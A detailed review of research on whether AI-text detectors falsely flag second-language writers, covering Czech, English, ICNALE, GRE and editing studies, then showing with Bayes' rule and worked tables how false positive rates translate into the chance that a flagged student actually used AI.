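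The Czech study *Different Time, Different Language*, by Adnan Al Ali, Jindřich Helcl and Jindřich Libovický, measured the outcome on real essays. They took 450 essays by learners who had studied Czech for at least two years and whose 23 first languages included Russian, Chinese and Arabic. For comparison, they chose 450 essays of similar length by Czech schoolchildren. They calculated entropy with Llama 3.2, a much newer model than GPT-2, and left out the first 50 tokens of each text, where a model has too little context to make good predictions. They also recalculated entropy for the English essays from 2023:

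| Essays | Number | Mean entropy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners of Czech | 450 | 3.48 | 0.57 |
| Czech schoolchildren | 450 | 3.19 | 0.49 |
| Proficient learners of Czech (C1 or C2) | 29 | 2.97 | 0.36 |
| Czech pupils aged 16 to 18 | 29 | 2.85 | 0.22 |
| TOEFL essays from 2023 study | 91 | 2.50 | 0.39 |
| American eighth-graders from 2023 study | 88 | 2.99 | 0.44 |

In English, the newer model reproduced the gap that Liang and colleagues had found with GPT-2, so the gap was not unique to an old model. In Czech, by contrast, the learners' essays were less predictable than the schoolchildren's. Al Ali and colleagues think that errors outweighed limited vocabulary because Czech's complicated word endings give learners more chances to make mistakes.

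These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much of the 2023 result perplexity could explain. If entropy is normally distributed, a detector that flags 5 per cent of native speakers' English essays would have a threshold of $2.99 - 1.645 \times 0.44 \approx 2.27$, and about 27 per cent of the TOEFL essays would fall below it. For the Czech essays, the threshold would be 2.38, and only about 3 per cent of the learners' essays would fall below it. A detector that used only entropy would therefore flag learners much more often than native speakers in English, but slightly less often in Czech. However, 27 per cent is less than half of the 61 per cent that Liang and colleagues observed. Either the gap measured with GPT-2 was exaggerated or the 2023 detectors also relied on something else.

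Genre affected entropy more than native language did. Human-written Wikipedia articles averaged 2.40, while a broad collection of Czech newspapers, magazines and books averaged 3.30, a difference three times as large as the one between learners and schoolchildren. Abstracts of university theses from before ChatGPT averaged 2.34, close to the 2.14 average for text that GPT-4o wrote to match the newspapers and books. A threshold that works for school essays could therefore flag a large share of human-written thesis abstracts.

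In the Czech figures, entropy was lower for the proficient learners than for the others. One might expect intermediate learners to write the most predictable essays instead, because errors become rarer as learners improve but reliance on safe vocabulary lasts longer. The comparison is weak, however. Al Ali and colleagues started with 118 texts by proficient learners, found that these still contained frequent errors, and kept only the 29 longest. Of those 29 writers, 24 spoke another Slavic language, which gave them a head start in Czech vocabulary. Their texts were also longer than the other learners' essays, and the extra context tends to make later words easier for a model to predict.

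### Czech detectors and the English essays again

Al Ali and colleagues then tested three detectors. Two were their own, which they trained on Czech texts by people and by GPT-4o: a simple classifier that uses word frequencies, and a neural network based on RobeCzech, a Czech version of RoBERTa. The third was Plagramme, a commercial detector that handles many languages. The false positive rates, in per cent, were:

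| Essays | Word-frequency classifier | RobeCzech detector | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners of Czech | 8.7 | 32.6 | 2.0 |
| Czech schoolchildren | 6.2 | 37.7 | 1.0 |
| Proficient learners | 24.1 | 75.9 | 0.0 |
| Czech pupils aged 16 to 18 | 24.1 | 66.2 | 3.5 |
| TOEFL essays from 2023 study | not tested | not tested | 23.1 |
| American eighth-graders from 2023 study | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |

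None of the three detectors was consistently worse on learners of Czech, but the two homemade ones performed badly on every group. The word-frequency classifier also flagged 80 per cent of the thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT. Plagramme did much better, but it was tested on only 29 essays by proficient learners. It flagged none of them, which is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 12 per cent. This is the most important comparison in the study, because limited vocabulary should cause the most trouble for proficient learners, who make few errors, but it also has the least data.

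On the English essays, Plagramme flagged 21 of the 91 TOEFL essays (23 per cent) and none of the essays by eighth-graders, who were native speakers. Al Ali and colleagues describe this as progress, because the best of the seven detectors tested in 2023 had flagged 48 per cent of the TOEFL essays. The comparison may overstate the improvement, because Liang and colleagues put their essays on GitHub in 2023, and a developer could have trained a later detector on them.

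Perplexity does not seem to explain which TOEFL essays Plagramme flagged. If the detector relied on it, essays with lower entropy would have received higher scores, but the correlation between entropy and score was between 0 and 0.04. Perplexity may still play some role, since a correlation measures only a straight-line relationship and Plagramme may use a different language model from Llama. But the result suggests that limited vocabulary, the explanation from 2023, is at least incomplete for newer detectors. Al Ali and colleagues do not know what the other factor is.

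### False cues

A formatting difference accidentally distorted the first results of the Czech study. The RobeCzech detector appeared strongly biased against learners, flagging 47.6 per cent of their essays and only 28.4 per cent of the schoolchildren's. The researchers then noticed that the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but prevent a line break. When they replaced these with ordinary spaces, the false positive rate for the schoolchildren rose to 57.6 per cent, higher than the learners' rate. The non-breaking space appeared nowhere in the training data, and Al Ali and colleagues suspect that the detector had learned to treat any rare token as a sign of a human writer.

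They retrained the detector on text with random characters and unusual spacing added, which produced the rates in the table above. Without the retraining, the study would have reported a large bias against learners that came entirely from how the schoolchildren's essays were saved. Other learner corpora have similar features, such as the codes that replace quotations in ICLE, which could have the same effect on a detector.

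Length can act as a false cue too. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, trained detectors on Kazakh texts by people and by models, after removing headings, formatting marks and invisible characters that differed between the two groups for reasons unrelated to authorship. Of the models' passages, 18.5 per cent had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5 per cent of the human ones. One detector flagged 7.6 per cent of full-length human passages but 24.4 per cent of human passages cut to their first 50 words. Learners in timed tests often write less than native speakers, so a detector that associates short texts with models would look biased against learners even if their language did not affect its results. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*, note that Verma and colleagues (2024) found worse results on learners' essays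 but could not tell whether language or length was responsible.

The most general evidence comes from Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*. They trained classifiers on 30 measurable features of text, such as vocabulary size and readability, using two standard collections. Much of the human writing in one collection was fiction, including passages whose authors had tried to disguise their style. The other drew on Wikipedia, Reddit and scientific papers. The classifiers did very well on the first collection and fairly well on the second, but much worse on collections they had not been trained on. The most important features also differed markedly between the two. The classifiers had partly learned the traits of particular collections rather than general signs of machine writing. Essays by second-language writers would be unfamiliar to classifiers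 trained on either collection.

### English learners in American schools

Stowe and colleagues avoided several problems of Liang and colleagues' 2023 study by comparing students in the same school system on the same kind of task. They combined three public collections of persuasive essays by American students aged about 11 to 18. Of the 41,743 essays, 10,664 were by students whose schools classed them as English-language learners, more than a hundred times as many second-language essays as in the 2023 study.

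Researchers ran 16 detectors, including Binoculars, RADAR and several trained classifiers. For each one, they fitted a regression to test whether learner status predicted its errors after accounting for gender, race, economic status, essay length and perplexity. Ten detectors were significantly more likely to label learners' essays machine-generated than other students' essays. The reverse was true for two, and four showed no significant difference.

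Most of these effects were small. With more than 40,000 essays, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so Stowe and colleagues also estimated how much learner status contributed to each regression compared with the other factors. They treated a share above 5 per cent as meaningful. Learner status exceeded that share for only four detectors, all of them mediocre or worse at telling model-written essays from human ones. The table shows these four with the three most accurate detectors. The middle column gives the probability that a detector scores a random model-written essay above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

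| Detector | Ability to separate people from models | Contribution of learner status |
|---|---|---|
| DeTeCtive (MAGE version) | 0.48 | 79.1% |
| Zippy | 0.26 | 14.8% |
| Ghostbuster | 0.67 | 6.5% |
| BiScope (essay version) | 0.81 | 5.3% |
| Binoculars | 0.91 | 0.5% |
| Glimpse | 0.95 | 0.9% |
| Desklib | 0.99 | 0.04% |

Detectors that can barely tell human essays from machine-generated ones must be responding to other differences between essays, many of which are associated with learner status. The best detectors made so few errors on these essays that learner status could have little effect on their accuracy. This is the most encouraging result for second-language writers in the research on English, but it applies only to detectors that work well on the kind of essay being tested.

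The regression may understate the harm to learners because it holds perplexity constant. If a detector flags learners because their essays have low perplexity, the regression removes that part of the effect, even though a false accusation harms a student just as much when low perplexity explains it. The remaining effect shows that some detectors flag learners more often for reasons beyond perplexity and length, which agrees with the Czech researchers' result for Plagramme.

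The data may also overstate the effect for another reason. One of the three collections, ELLIPSE, contains only learners' essays and supplies at least 44 per cent of all the learners' essays in the study. Any peculiarity in how its files were prepared would look like an effect of learner status, much as the non-breaking spaces did in Czech. Stowe and colleagues removed duplicates but did not report a comparison within a single collection in their main analysis.

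Detectors flagged essays by non-White learners much more often than essays by White learners, and the gap was wider for boys than for girls. The regression did not include first language or level of English, so the racial gap could partly reflect differences in those. Stowe and colleagues also asked expert readers to judge the essays. The readers showed no significant bias, but they were right only 45 to 53 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

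### Proficiency levels in ICNALE

Li and Wan used a learner corpus with graded proficiency levels, so they could compare learners with one another. They took both ICNALE essays from each of 2,569 writers, 5,138 in total. They then had 12 open models write 61,656 essays on the same topics, telling each model to imitate a writer with a particular gender, field of study, CEFR level and language background. They ran ten detectors and set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 5 per cent of the human texts.

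Accuracy differed significantly between proficiency levels for all ten detectors after Li and Wan adjusted for the other characteristics. The evidence is weak for one detector, because a p-value of 0.037 is not unusual when a researcher tests ten detectors. The other nine had p-values below 0.0002. The writer's gender had no significant effect on any detector's accuracy.

Seven of the ten detectors had their lowest adjusted accuracy on native speakers, the opposite of what one would expect if detectors were biased against learners. Binoculars, for example, was right 94.8 per cent of the time for writers at A2 and 89.8 per cent for native speakers. GLTR's accuracy fell with each level, from 83.7 per cent at A2 to 71.8 per cent for native speakers. DetectGPT became more accurate from A2 to B2 but was least accurate for native speakers.

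These figures say little about false accusations, because they pool human and model essays. For each human essay there were 12 by models, so if FPR is the false positive rate and DR the detection rate, a group's accuracy before adjustment is:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{(1-\mathrm{FPR}) + 12\,\mathrm{DR}}{13}$$

Suppose that a detector wrongly flags 10 per cent of A2 learners' essays and 1 per cent of native speakers', and catches 95 per cent of the model essays that imitate A2 learners and 89 per cent of those that imitate native speakers. Its accuracy is 94.6 per cent for the learners and 89.8 per cent for the native speakers, almost the same as the reported figures for Binoculars. If the two false positive rates are swapped, the accuracies become 95.3 and 89.1 per cent. The published figures are therefore consistent with a heavy bias against either group, or with none. They mostly reflect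 how easily detectors caught the models' imitations of each group. A program that called every text machine-generated would score 92.3 per cent, better than Binoculars did on native speakers.

The sample also included few native speakers. They made up only 73 of the 2,569 writers and wrote 146 essays. A detector with a true false positive rate of 5 per cent would flag about seven of these essays, but by chance it could flag anywhere from two to 13. The analysis also counted the same 73 people twice, as a proficiency level and as a language background, and reported identical figures for both. A regression cannot separate two labels that always occur together and may divide a single effect between them. The true gap between native speakers and learners could therefore be larger than reported.

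Learners wrote 97 per cent of the human essays. If Li and Wan set each threshold on these essays, as their description suggests, the average false positive rate for learners must be close to 5 per cent for any detector. The rate could still be well above that average at some levels, but they did not publish rates for each level. A university that buys a detector does not usually get a threshold set on its own second-language students.

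### Detectors trained on the same test

Testing organisations can train a detector on the kind of writing they need to judge. Yang Jiang, a research scientist at ETS, and three colleagues did this in *Detecting ChatGPT-generated essays in a large-scale writing assessment* (2024). They trained detectors on essays from the GRE, the graduate admissions test that ETS runs, and on essays that ChatGPT wrote for the test. The detectors identified ChatGPT's essays with close to 100 per cent accuracy, and the researchers found no bias against non-native English speakers.

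They measured perplexity with GPT-2, as Liang and colleagues had done in 2023, so using an old language model does not by itself make a detector unfair. The difference lies in what else the detector has learned. A classifier trained on thousands of essays by second-language writers, labelled as human, can learn to give plain wording less weight as a sign of machine-generated text. The classifier that Kendro and colleagues trained on TOEFL-style answers also distinguished human from machine-generated text, but it could not tell first-language writers from second-language writers.

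The GRE is unusually favourable for detection. The questions are known in advance, candidates write under supervision within a time limit, and ETS holds large numbers of essays whose origin is certain for each question. When a detector makes almost no errors, few can fall unfairly on any group of writers. Teachers who set a new question every term have none of these advantages, and the GRE results do not show how the same detectors would perform on a coursework essay or on text from a model they were not trained on.

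### Why the results disagree

The studies seem to contradict one another mainly because they compared different groups of writers, set thresholds on different texts and measured different outcomes.

| Study | Second-language essays | Compared with | Threshold set on | Result for second-language writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 91 TOEFL essays by Chinese writers | American eighth-graders | Whatever each developer chose | 61% flagged, against 5% |
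| *Different Time, Different Language*, Czech essays | 450, plus 29 proficient | Czech schoolchildren | Whatever each detector came with | No consistent disadvantage |
| *Different Time, Different Language*, English essays | The 91 from 2023 | American eighth-graders | Whatever Plagramme came with | 23% flagged, against 0% |
| Stowe and colleagues | 10,664 by learners in American schools | Classmates in the same age range | 1,000 essays, human and machine | More flags from 10 of 16 detectors, mostly by small margins |
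| Li and Wan | 4,992 by Asian learners | 146 by native speakers | Human essays, mostly by learners | Accuracy varies with level; false positive rates not reported |
| Jiang and colleagues | GRE essays | Native speakers taking the same test | The same test | No bias |

Where the threshold and the training data came from probably explains most of the variation. The two results with large gaps, both on the 2023 English essays, come from commercial or public detectors that the researchers used unmodified. The gaps became small or disappeared when researchers adjusted or trained the detectors on essays similar to those under test. Detectors can do badly on unfamiliar writing. In Ozaman's work, Desklib, the most accurate of the 16 detectors on American school essays, flagged 59 per cent of Kazakh passages written by people. Setting a threshold on suitable text helps, but it takes many texts. Ozaman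 calculated that a threshold set on 391 human passages to flag 1 per cent of human writing could actually flag between 0.4 and 2.6 per cent.

The balance between errors and plain wording explains some of the remaining differences. In Czech, errors pushed learners' entropy above that of native speakers, so a detector that relied on entropy would have been less likely to flag the learners. The TOEFL essays seem to have had enough correct, predictable English to bring their entropy below that of the eighth-graders' essays. Other combinations of language, level and comparison group could produce either result. None of the studies in the table reported false positive rates by the writer's first language, so they don't show whether a Korean speaker and a Dutch speaker at the same level are equally likely to be wrongly flagged.

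Researchers also disagree about why detectors with no explicit perplexity rule still flag some second-language writers more often. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that trained detectors rely largely on the same signal as zero-shot ones, which is how typical a text is according to a language model. A simple classifier built on an untuned language model did as well as Binoculars or better in 18 of 20 settings. The paper also presents a mathematical result that, if detectors decide by typicality, developers cannot fully remove the bias against typical human writing without weakening the detector. But equal performance does not prove that two detectors use the same signal, and Plagramme's scores on the TOEFL essays had almost no correlation with entropy. If Plagramme was reacting to some other feature of those 21 essays, such as a memorised template or an accident of formatting, its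 developers could identify the feature and correct for it. Researchers could test this by changing one feature of the flagged essays at a time, as Liang and colleagues did with vocabulary, to see which changes stop the detector from flagging them.

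## Human-written text before and after editing

Researchers can avoid most of the problems of comparing TOEFL essays with eighth-graders' essays by comparing a text with an edited version of itself. The author, topic and content stay the same and only the language changes, so any change in a detector's score must come from the language. This comparison shows whether polishing a text's language affects its score, but not whether the detector flags second-language writers more often than native speakers.

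### Professional editing

Park and colleagues used this design on 135,389 documents that second-language writers sent to the editing company Wordvice between 2018 and 2025. About 53 per cent were academic papers and 38 per cent were for admissions applications. A native-speaking editor revised each document. Company rules allowed AI tools for catching mechanical errors, such as wrong punctuation, but not for rewriting. In a sample of 6,000 documents, the median document had 196 edits, but the median change in length was only 6.5 words.

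The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions, converted each score to a scale from 0 to 1, and treated anything above 0.5 as flagged. These are the results for 2018 to 2022, when every flag counted as a false positive:

| Family | Detector | Flagged before editing | Flagged after editing | Change in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token statistics | Log-Rank | 100.0% | 100.0% | +0.002 |
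| Token statistics | Log-Likelihood | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.004 |
| Token statistics | Entropy | 99.8% | 99.9% | +0.017 |
| Token statistics | GLTR | 99.9% | 99.9% | +0.015 |
| Zero-shot | Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% | +0.046 |
| Zero-shot | LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% | +0.034 |
| Zero-shot | DetectLLM-LRR | 0.2% | 0.3% | +0.003 |
| Zero-shot | DiVeye | 0.4% | 0.6% | +0.022 |
| Zero-shot | BiScope | 0.6% | 0.3% | −0.023 |
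| Zero-shot | Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% | −0.002 |
| Trained classifier | RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% | +0.008 |
| Trained classifier | MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% | −0.091 |
| Trained classifier | RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% | −0.017 |

The rates near 100 per cent mostly reflect the threshold. For Log-Likelihood, Park and colleagues calculated the score as

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2(L+5)}}$$

where $L$ is the average log-probability per token. The score passes 0.5 whenever $L$ is above −5, which means a perplexity below about 148. The American eighth-graders' essays had an average entropy of 2.99 when measured with Llama 3.2, or a perplexity of about 20. Other language models give somewhat different figures, but a cutoff of 148 would flag almost any ordinary English, whoever wrote it.

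### Why scores moved in opposite directions

Editing raised the scores of all four token-statistics detectors, probably because correcting errors makes a text more predictable. The scores of Fast-DetectGPT and LastDE+, which also use token probabilities, rose too. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, richer word choice reduced the number of flags. But the Wordvice editors barely changed the variety of vocabulary (the type-token ratio rose from 0.407 to 0.412), so corrections probably mattered more than new words.

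After editing, MAGE's predictions moved towards "human", and Park and colleagues could not identify which patterns it had learned. Before editing, MAGE flagged 25.3 per cent of the 57,207 documents that needed the most editing, compared with 19.2 per cent of all the original documents. After editing, it flagged only 9.4 per cent of the same 57,207. These documents presumably began with weaker English, so MAGE seems more likely to flag weak English, which would put less proficient writers at a disadvantage. Not all trained classifiers behave this way, as RoBERTa's scores rose slightly after editing.

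How far the scores moved depended on how much the editors changed. Park and colleagues measured this with the edit ratio, the number of characters deleted and added divided by the length of the original. Deleting 20 characters from a 200-character passage and adding 30 gives a ratio of 0.25. MAGE's average score fell by 0.032 in the fifth of documents with the lightest editing and by 0.214 in the fifth with the heaviest. The Entropy detector's score fell by 0.009 in the lightest fifth and rose by 0.032 in the heaviest. These trends are clear across thousands of documents, but the edit ratio explains at most 4 per cent of the variation in how far a score moved, so it would be a poor guide to what editing will do to the score of one student's essay.

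For seven of the 13 detectors, the shift was at least a small effect by the usual convention. Editing had less effect on documents from 2023 onwards. By then, authors may have polished their drafts with a chatbot before sending them to an editor. If so, more of the drafts contained AI-written wording, yet MAGE flagged 10.1 per cent of them, down from 21.9 per cent in the earlier period. That would make sense if MAGE responds more to weak English than to machine authorship.

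### Limits of the editing study

Park and colleagues state that the differences between the two versions do not depend on the 0.5 threshold. This is true of the change in score, but the change in false positive rate counts only documents that cross the threshold. They also give a second set of rates for 2018 to 2022 without explaining why it differs. The main pattern is the same in that set, with MAGE's rate falling from 21.9 to 8.9 per cent and Fast-DetectGPT's rising from 24.7 to 30.1 per cent, but DiVeye's rate falls instead of rising.

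The study has no AI-written texts, so Binoculars' rate of 0 per cent could mean that it is accurate or that it flags nothing at this threshold. The published conversion is another reason for doubt, because it gives a higher machine score to a higher Binoculars ratio, whereas in the original method a low ratio indicates machine text. Unless the researchers inverted the ratio first, the Binoculars results are reversed.

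Because the study includes no native authors, it cannot show how much of any false positive rate is specific to second-language writers. Its results also may not apply to ordinary student essays. One of the three researchers works at Wordvice, which has a commercial interest in how detectors treat edited text. The mixed results do not obviously favour the company, but researchers without that connection should repeat the study.

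### Proofreading by people and by models

Sung, Csuros and Sung (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing*, used a part of ICNALE that pairs 656 learner essays with versions corrected by professional proofreaders. They asked ChatGPT-4o and two small open models, Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, to proofread the same essays. The table shows the average change from the learner's original:

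| Measure | Professionals | ChatGPT-4o | Llama 3.1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words in the essay | +0.6 | +20.0 | +16.7 | +16.8 |
| Type-token ratio, averaged over short stretches | +0.01 | +0.07 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Strength of word pairs (mutual information) | +0.35 | +0.65 | +0.62 | +0.60 |

The professionals and the models both produced more strongly associated word pairs, but only the models made the vocabulary more varied. ChatGPT-4o raised the number of different words in essays of 200 to 300 words by about 20, while lengthening the essays by only about six words on average. It also used more nominalisations and more adjectives before nouns. Model proofreading strengthened the word pairs so much that it became harder to tell weaker learners from stronger ones.

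If the short stretches were 50 words long, as is usual, ChatGPT-4o raised the number of different words in each by about 3.5. Kendro and colleagues found a gap of 3.0 between people and ChatGPT-4 on a similar measure. Asking ChatGPT-4o to proofread a learner's essay can therefore change its vocabulary about as much as having ChatGPT-4 write it, although the learners may have started from a lower level than the people in that study.

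Some of the difference may come from the instructions. ICNALE told its proofreaders not to rewrite the essays, add content or change the organisation, but the models' prompt did not include these limits. The proofreaders also varied in how much they edited. When all five corrected the same eight essays, the average number of words they edited ranged from 40 to about 60.

Students who use a chatbot can also ignore its suggestions. Thewissen (2025), in *AI Meets Academic Writing*, compared two versions of essays by 91 Dutch-speaking students at the University of Antwerp. The students wrote about 500 words in class, then revised their essays at home using ChatGPT. Annotators tagged the errors with the Louvain scheme. The revised essays still contained numerous errors of every type, but their vocabulary was much more varied, and some passages were very unlike learner writing. Accuracy and lexical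 diversity were not strongly correlated. No group revised at home without ChatGPT, so extra time and dictionaries may account for some of the new vocabulary.

An essay can combine a learner's errors with a language model's vocabulary. A teacher who takes errors as proof of human writing would judge it human-written, while a detector that relies on lexical diversity might flag it as machine-generated.

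### Detecting AI editing

Many detectors flag human text that a model has only slightly edited. Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, had five models polish 300 human texts to different degrees and ran 12 detectors on the results. GLTR flagged 6.8 per cent of the original texts but 40.9 per cent of those that GPT-4o had polished to an "extremely minor" degree. RoBERTa-large flagged 47.7 per cent of texts with minor polishing and 52.0 per cent of those with major polishing, so its flag rate barely reflected how much the model had changed.

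A continuous score can express the degree of editing better than a yes-or-no label. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) presents a model trained to estimate how far AI editing has moved a text from its original. The model learned from pairs of original and edited texts, but needs only the edited version to produce a score. It distinguished unedited human texts from texts that AI had edited or written with 94 per cent accuracy. Several of the researchers work for Pangram, which sells an AI-text detector.

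*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to individual words. During training, each edited text was matched with its original, and the words a model had changed were marked with how much they had changed. The detector estimates the share of words edited, $Q$, and the average strength of those edits, $M$, then multiplies them to get an overall score. If a model lightly edits half the words in one essay ($Q = 0.5$, $M = 0.2$) and heavily rewrites an eighth of the words in another ($Q = 0.125$, $M = 0.8$), both essays score 0.1, but the separate values of $Q$ and $M$ distinguish them.

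Bao and colleagues tested MixDetect on 86 texts that people had revised, to check that it was not just reacting to revision. The average score was 0.011 both before and after human revision, but 0.594 when AI had edited the text. Every AI-edited text scored higher than both of its human versions. Correcting mistakes with Grammarly, a writing assistant, changed the scores only slightly. MixDetect may therefore miss students who use AI only to correct errors, which is a problem only where universities forbid this.

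Simple measures of style separate edited from fully generated text better than they separate edited from human text. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, calculated 14 such measures, including lexical diversity and sentence length, for human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. A classifier using them ranked a generated text as more machine-like than an edited one 98 per cent of the time, and an edited text as more machine-like than a human one 80 per cent of the time. The better version of EditLens scored 85 and 97 per cent, respectively, and averaging its scores with the classifier's gave 99 and 94 per cent.

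None of these tests focused on second-language writing. The human texts Thai and colleagues used for training were reviews, stories, web articles and news, and MixDetect was trained on the same collection. A detector trained on these texts might misclassify a professional's corrections to a learner's essay as AI editing.

### First-language traces in recent writing

Some corrections also remove evidence of the writer's first language (L1). *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, by Nabelanita Utami and Ryohei Sasano, measured how accurately two classifiers could identify the writer's L1 from computational linguistics abstracts. There were eight categories, with British and American English counted separately, so random guessing would be right 12.5 per cent of the time.

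| Period | First classifier (Qwen3) | Second classifier (Gemma 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 72.8% | 71.8% |
| 2016 to 2022 | 65.0% | 62.8% |
| 2023 to 2025 | 63.3% | 59.0% |

Most of the decline came before ChatGPT. Only the first drop is statistically significant, and Utami and Sasano link it to neural machine translation, which Google introduced in 2016. But with only 400 abstracts per period, the test could easily have missed a further fall of several percentage points. Traces of Japanese faded most consistently, while abstracts by Chinese speakers were about as easy to identify in the last period as in the first.

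The first-language labels are estimates. Utami and Sasano assigned a first language when an author's name and university pointed to the same country. This method would misclassify a Korean-speaking researcher with a German name at a German university. Changes in research topics could also have affected the classifiers.

In a separate experiment, models rewrote the abstracts using prompts that ranged from light proofreading to full improvement of fluency. When GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts from before 2016, the first classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.726 to 0.462. This fall was larger than the one between the first and last periods, probably because real authors use such tools more selectively. The classifier also attributed more abstracts by writers of other backgrounds to American authors. An essay without L1 traces could therefore have been written by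 a native speaker, a model, or a learner who had it corrected.

### What "human-written" can mean

A student who writes an essay without help supplies both the argument and the words, but with software, one can come from the student and the other from a machine. A Korean student might write an entire essay in Korean and have software translate it. The student came up with the argument and the order of the sentences, but the software chose every English word. Another student might ask a chatbot for an argument and put it into their own English. A style detector examines only the wording, so it could flag the first essay and clear the second.

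Machine translation may also be difficult to detect. According to *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, Shamardina and colleagues studied Russian text and recognised machine-translated texts with 62 per cent accuracy and freely generated ones with 99 per cent accuracy. The models differed between the two tasks, which may account for some of the gap.

Even a perfect detector could not sort the words of some texts into human and machine ones. If a student writes one paragraph and a chatbot writes the next, a detector can look for the boundary between them. But if a chatbot paraphrases the student's paragraph, Thai and colleagues point out, both have contributed to every sentence. A learner's corrected essay is usually of this second kind, and so is a model's draft that a person has edited. Baumler and colleagues (2026) found that 81 people who edited model drafts brought the text closer to their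 own style, but the result still resembled the model's writing more than their own unaided work.

On present evidence, a detector trained on AI edits can often detect that a model has reworded much of a text, and style measures can help distinguish a reworded text from a fully generated one. Light correction is much harder to detect, and wording alone cannot show who came up with an essay's argument. Whether a student was allowed to use AI help depends on the institution's rules.

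The ICNALE essays that Sung and colleagues used would be good for testing detectors on second-language writing, because each learner's original comes with a professional's correction and three model-proofread versions. Researchers could run EditLens or MixDetect on all five versions and compare the results at each CEFR level. If the professionals' corrections scored as low as the originals, students could have a tutor correct their English without raising the risk that these detectors would wrongly flag their work as machine-generated.

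## What a false positive rate means for the person accused

A misconduct panel needs to know what share of flagged essays are machine-written. That share depends on how many of the submitted essays were machine-written and how many of those the detector catches, as well as on the false positive rate.

### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule combines these quantities. If $p$ is the base rate (the share of all essays that are machine-written), DR the detection rate and FPR the false positive rate, then

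$$P(\text{machine-written} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p \cdot \mathrm{DR}}{p \cdot \mathrm{DR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written and a detector catches 90 of them. With a false positive rate of 1 per cent, it also flags 9 of the 900 human essays, so 91 per cent of the flagged essays (90 of 99) are machine-written. At 5 per cent, it flags 45 human essays and the share falls to 67 per cent. At 23.1 per cent, Plagramme's rate on the TOEFL essays, it flags 208 human essays and the share falls to 30 per cent.

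Of these inputs, only the 23.1 per cent false positive rate was measured. The 10 per cent base rate and 90 per cent detection rate are invented, and the 1 and 5 per cent are round numbers. The measured rate is uncertain because it comes from 91 essays. The true rate could plausibly lie between 16 and 33 per cent, in which case between 23 and 39 per cent of flags would be right.

The base rate matters as much as the detector. With the detection rate still at 90 per cent, the probability that a flagged essay is machine-written is:

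| Base rate | False positive rate 1% | False positive rate 5% | False positive rate 23.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48% | 15% | 4% |
| 10% | 91% | 67% | 30% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 80% |

A university rarely knows which row applies to it. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), on detecting students who copy answers from AI assistants, therefore gives results for base rates of 1 and 5 per cent. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026) recommends replacing the verdict "AI detected" with an estimated probability that the writer broke the rules, and stating the assumptions behind the estimate.

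Detectors that report a percentage have the same problem. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) points out that a score such as "98% AI-generated" is a probability of machine authorship only at a particular base rate, which depends on how the developer calibrated the detector.

People often overlook base rates, even when their job is to interpret tests. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80 per cent of breast cancers and correctly clears 90 per cent of healthy women. If 1 per cent of the women screened have cancer, only about 7 per cent of those who test positive have it, but physicians often say 80 per cent. A panel could similarly hear "5 per cent false positives" and conclude that 95 per cent of accused students are guilty.

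The false positive rate also depends on what counts as a flag. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low rates when only GPTZero's "AI" label counted, and rates about ten times higher when "mixed" labels and low-confidence results counted too. If a university broadened its definition in the same way and its false positive rate rose from 1 to 10 per cent, at most 53 per cent of its flags would be correct if 10 per cent of essays were machine-written, even if the broader definition caught all of those essays.

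### Several essays and several detectors

If a detector has a false positive rate of 1 per cent and its errors fall at random, an honest student who hands in 40 essays during a degree would have a 33 per cent chance of being falsely flagged at least once. At 5 per cent, the chance would be 87 per cent.

Errors are probably not random, because detectors respond to style and a student's style carries over from one essay to the next. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, therefore defines a false positive rate for each student. An average of 5 per cent could mean that every student faces a 5 per cent risk on each essay. It could also mean that the detector flags every essay by one student in 20 and none by anyone else. In that case, a second flagged essay adds no evidence against a student, although a panel would probably see it as confirmation.

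A second detector may add little because detectors can wrongly flag the same essays. The seven detectors in the 2023 study flagged 61.2 per cent of the 91 TOEFL essays on average. All seven flagged 18 of the same essays, but if their errors had been independent, they would have all flagged at most about three.

### One threshold for two groups

Earlier, an invented example had perplexity averaging 60 in native speakers' essays and 50 in second-language writers' essays, with a standard deviation of 10 in both. Suppose that a university has 900 essays by native speakers and 100 by second-language writers, all human-written, and sets one threshold so that the detector flags 5 per cent of the whole collection. The threshold comes out at a perplexity of about 41.6:

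| Writers | Essays | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 900 | 30 | 3.3% |
| Second-language writers | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The university could truthfully report a false positive rate of 5 per cent, even though second-language writers would make up a tenth of the students but receive 40 per cent of the false flags. If they made up only 1 per cent of the students, their false positive rate would hardly affect the overall rate.

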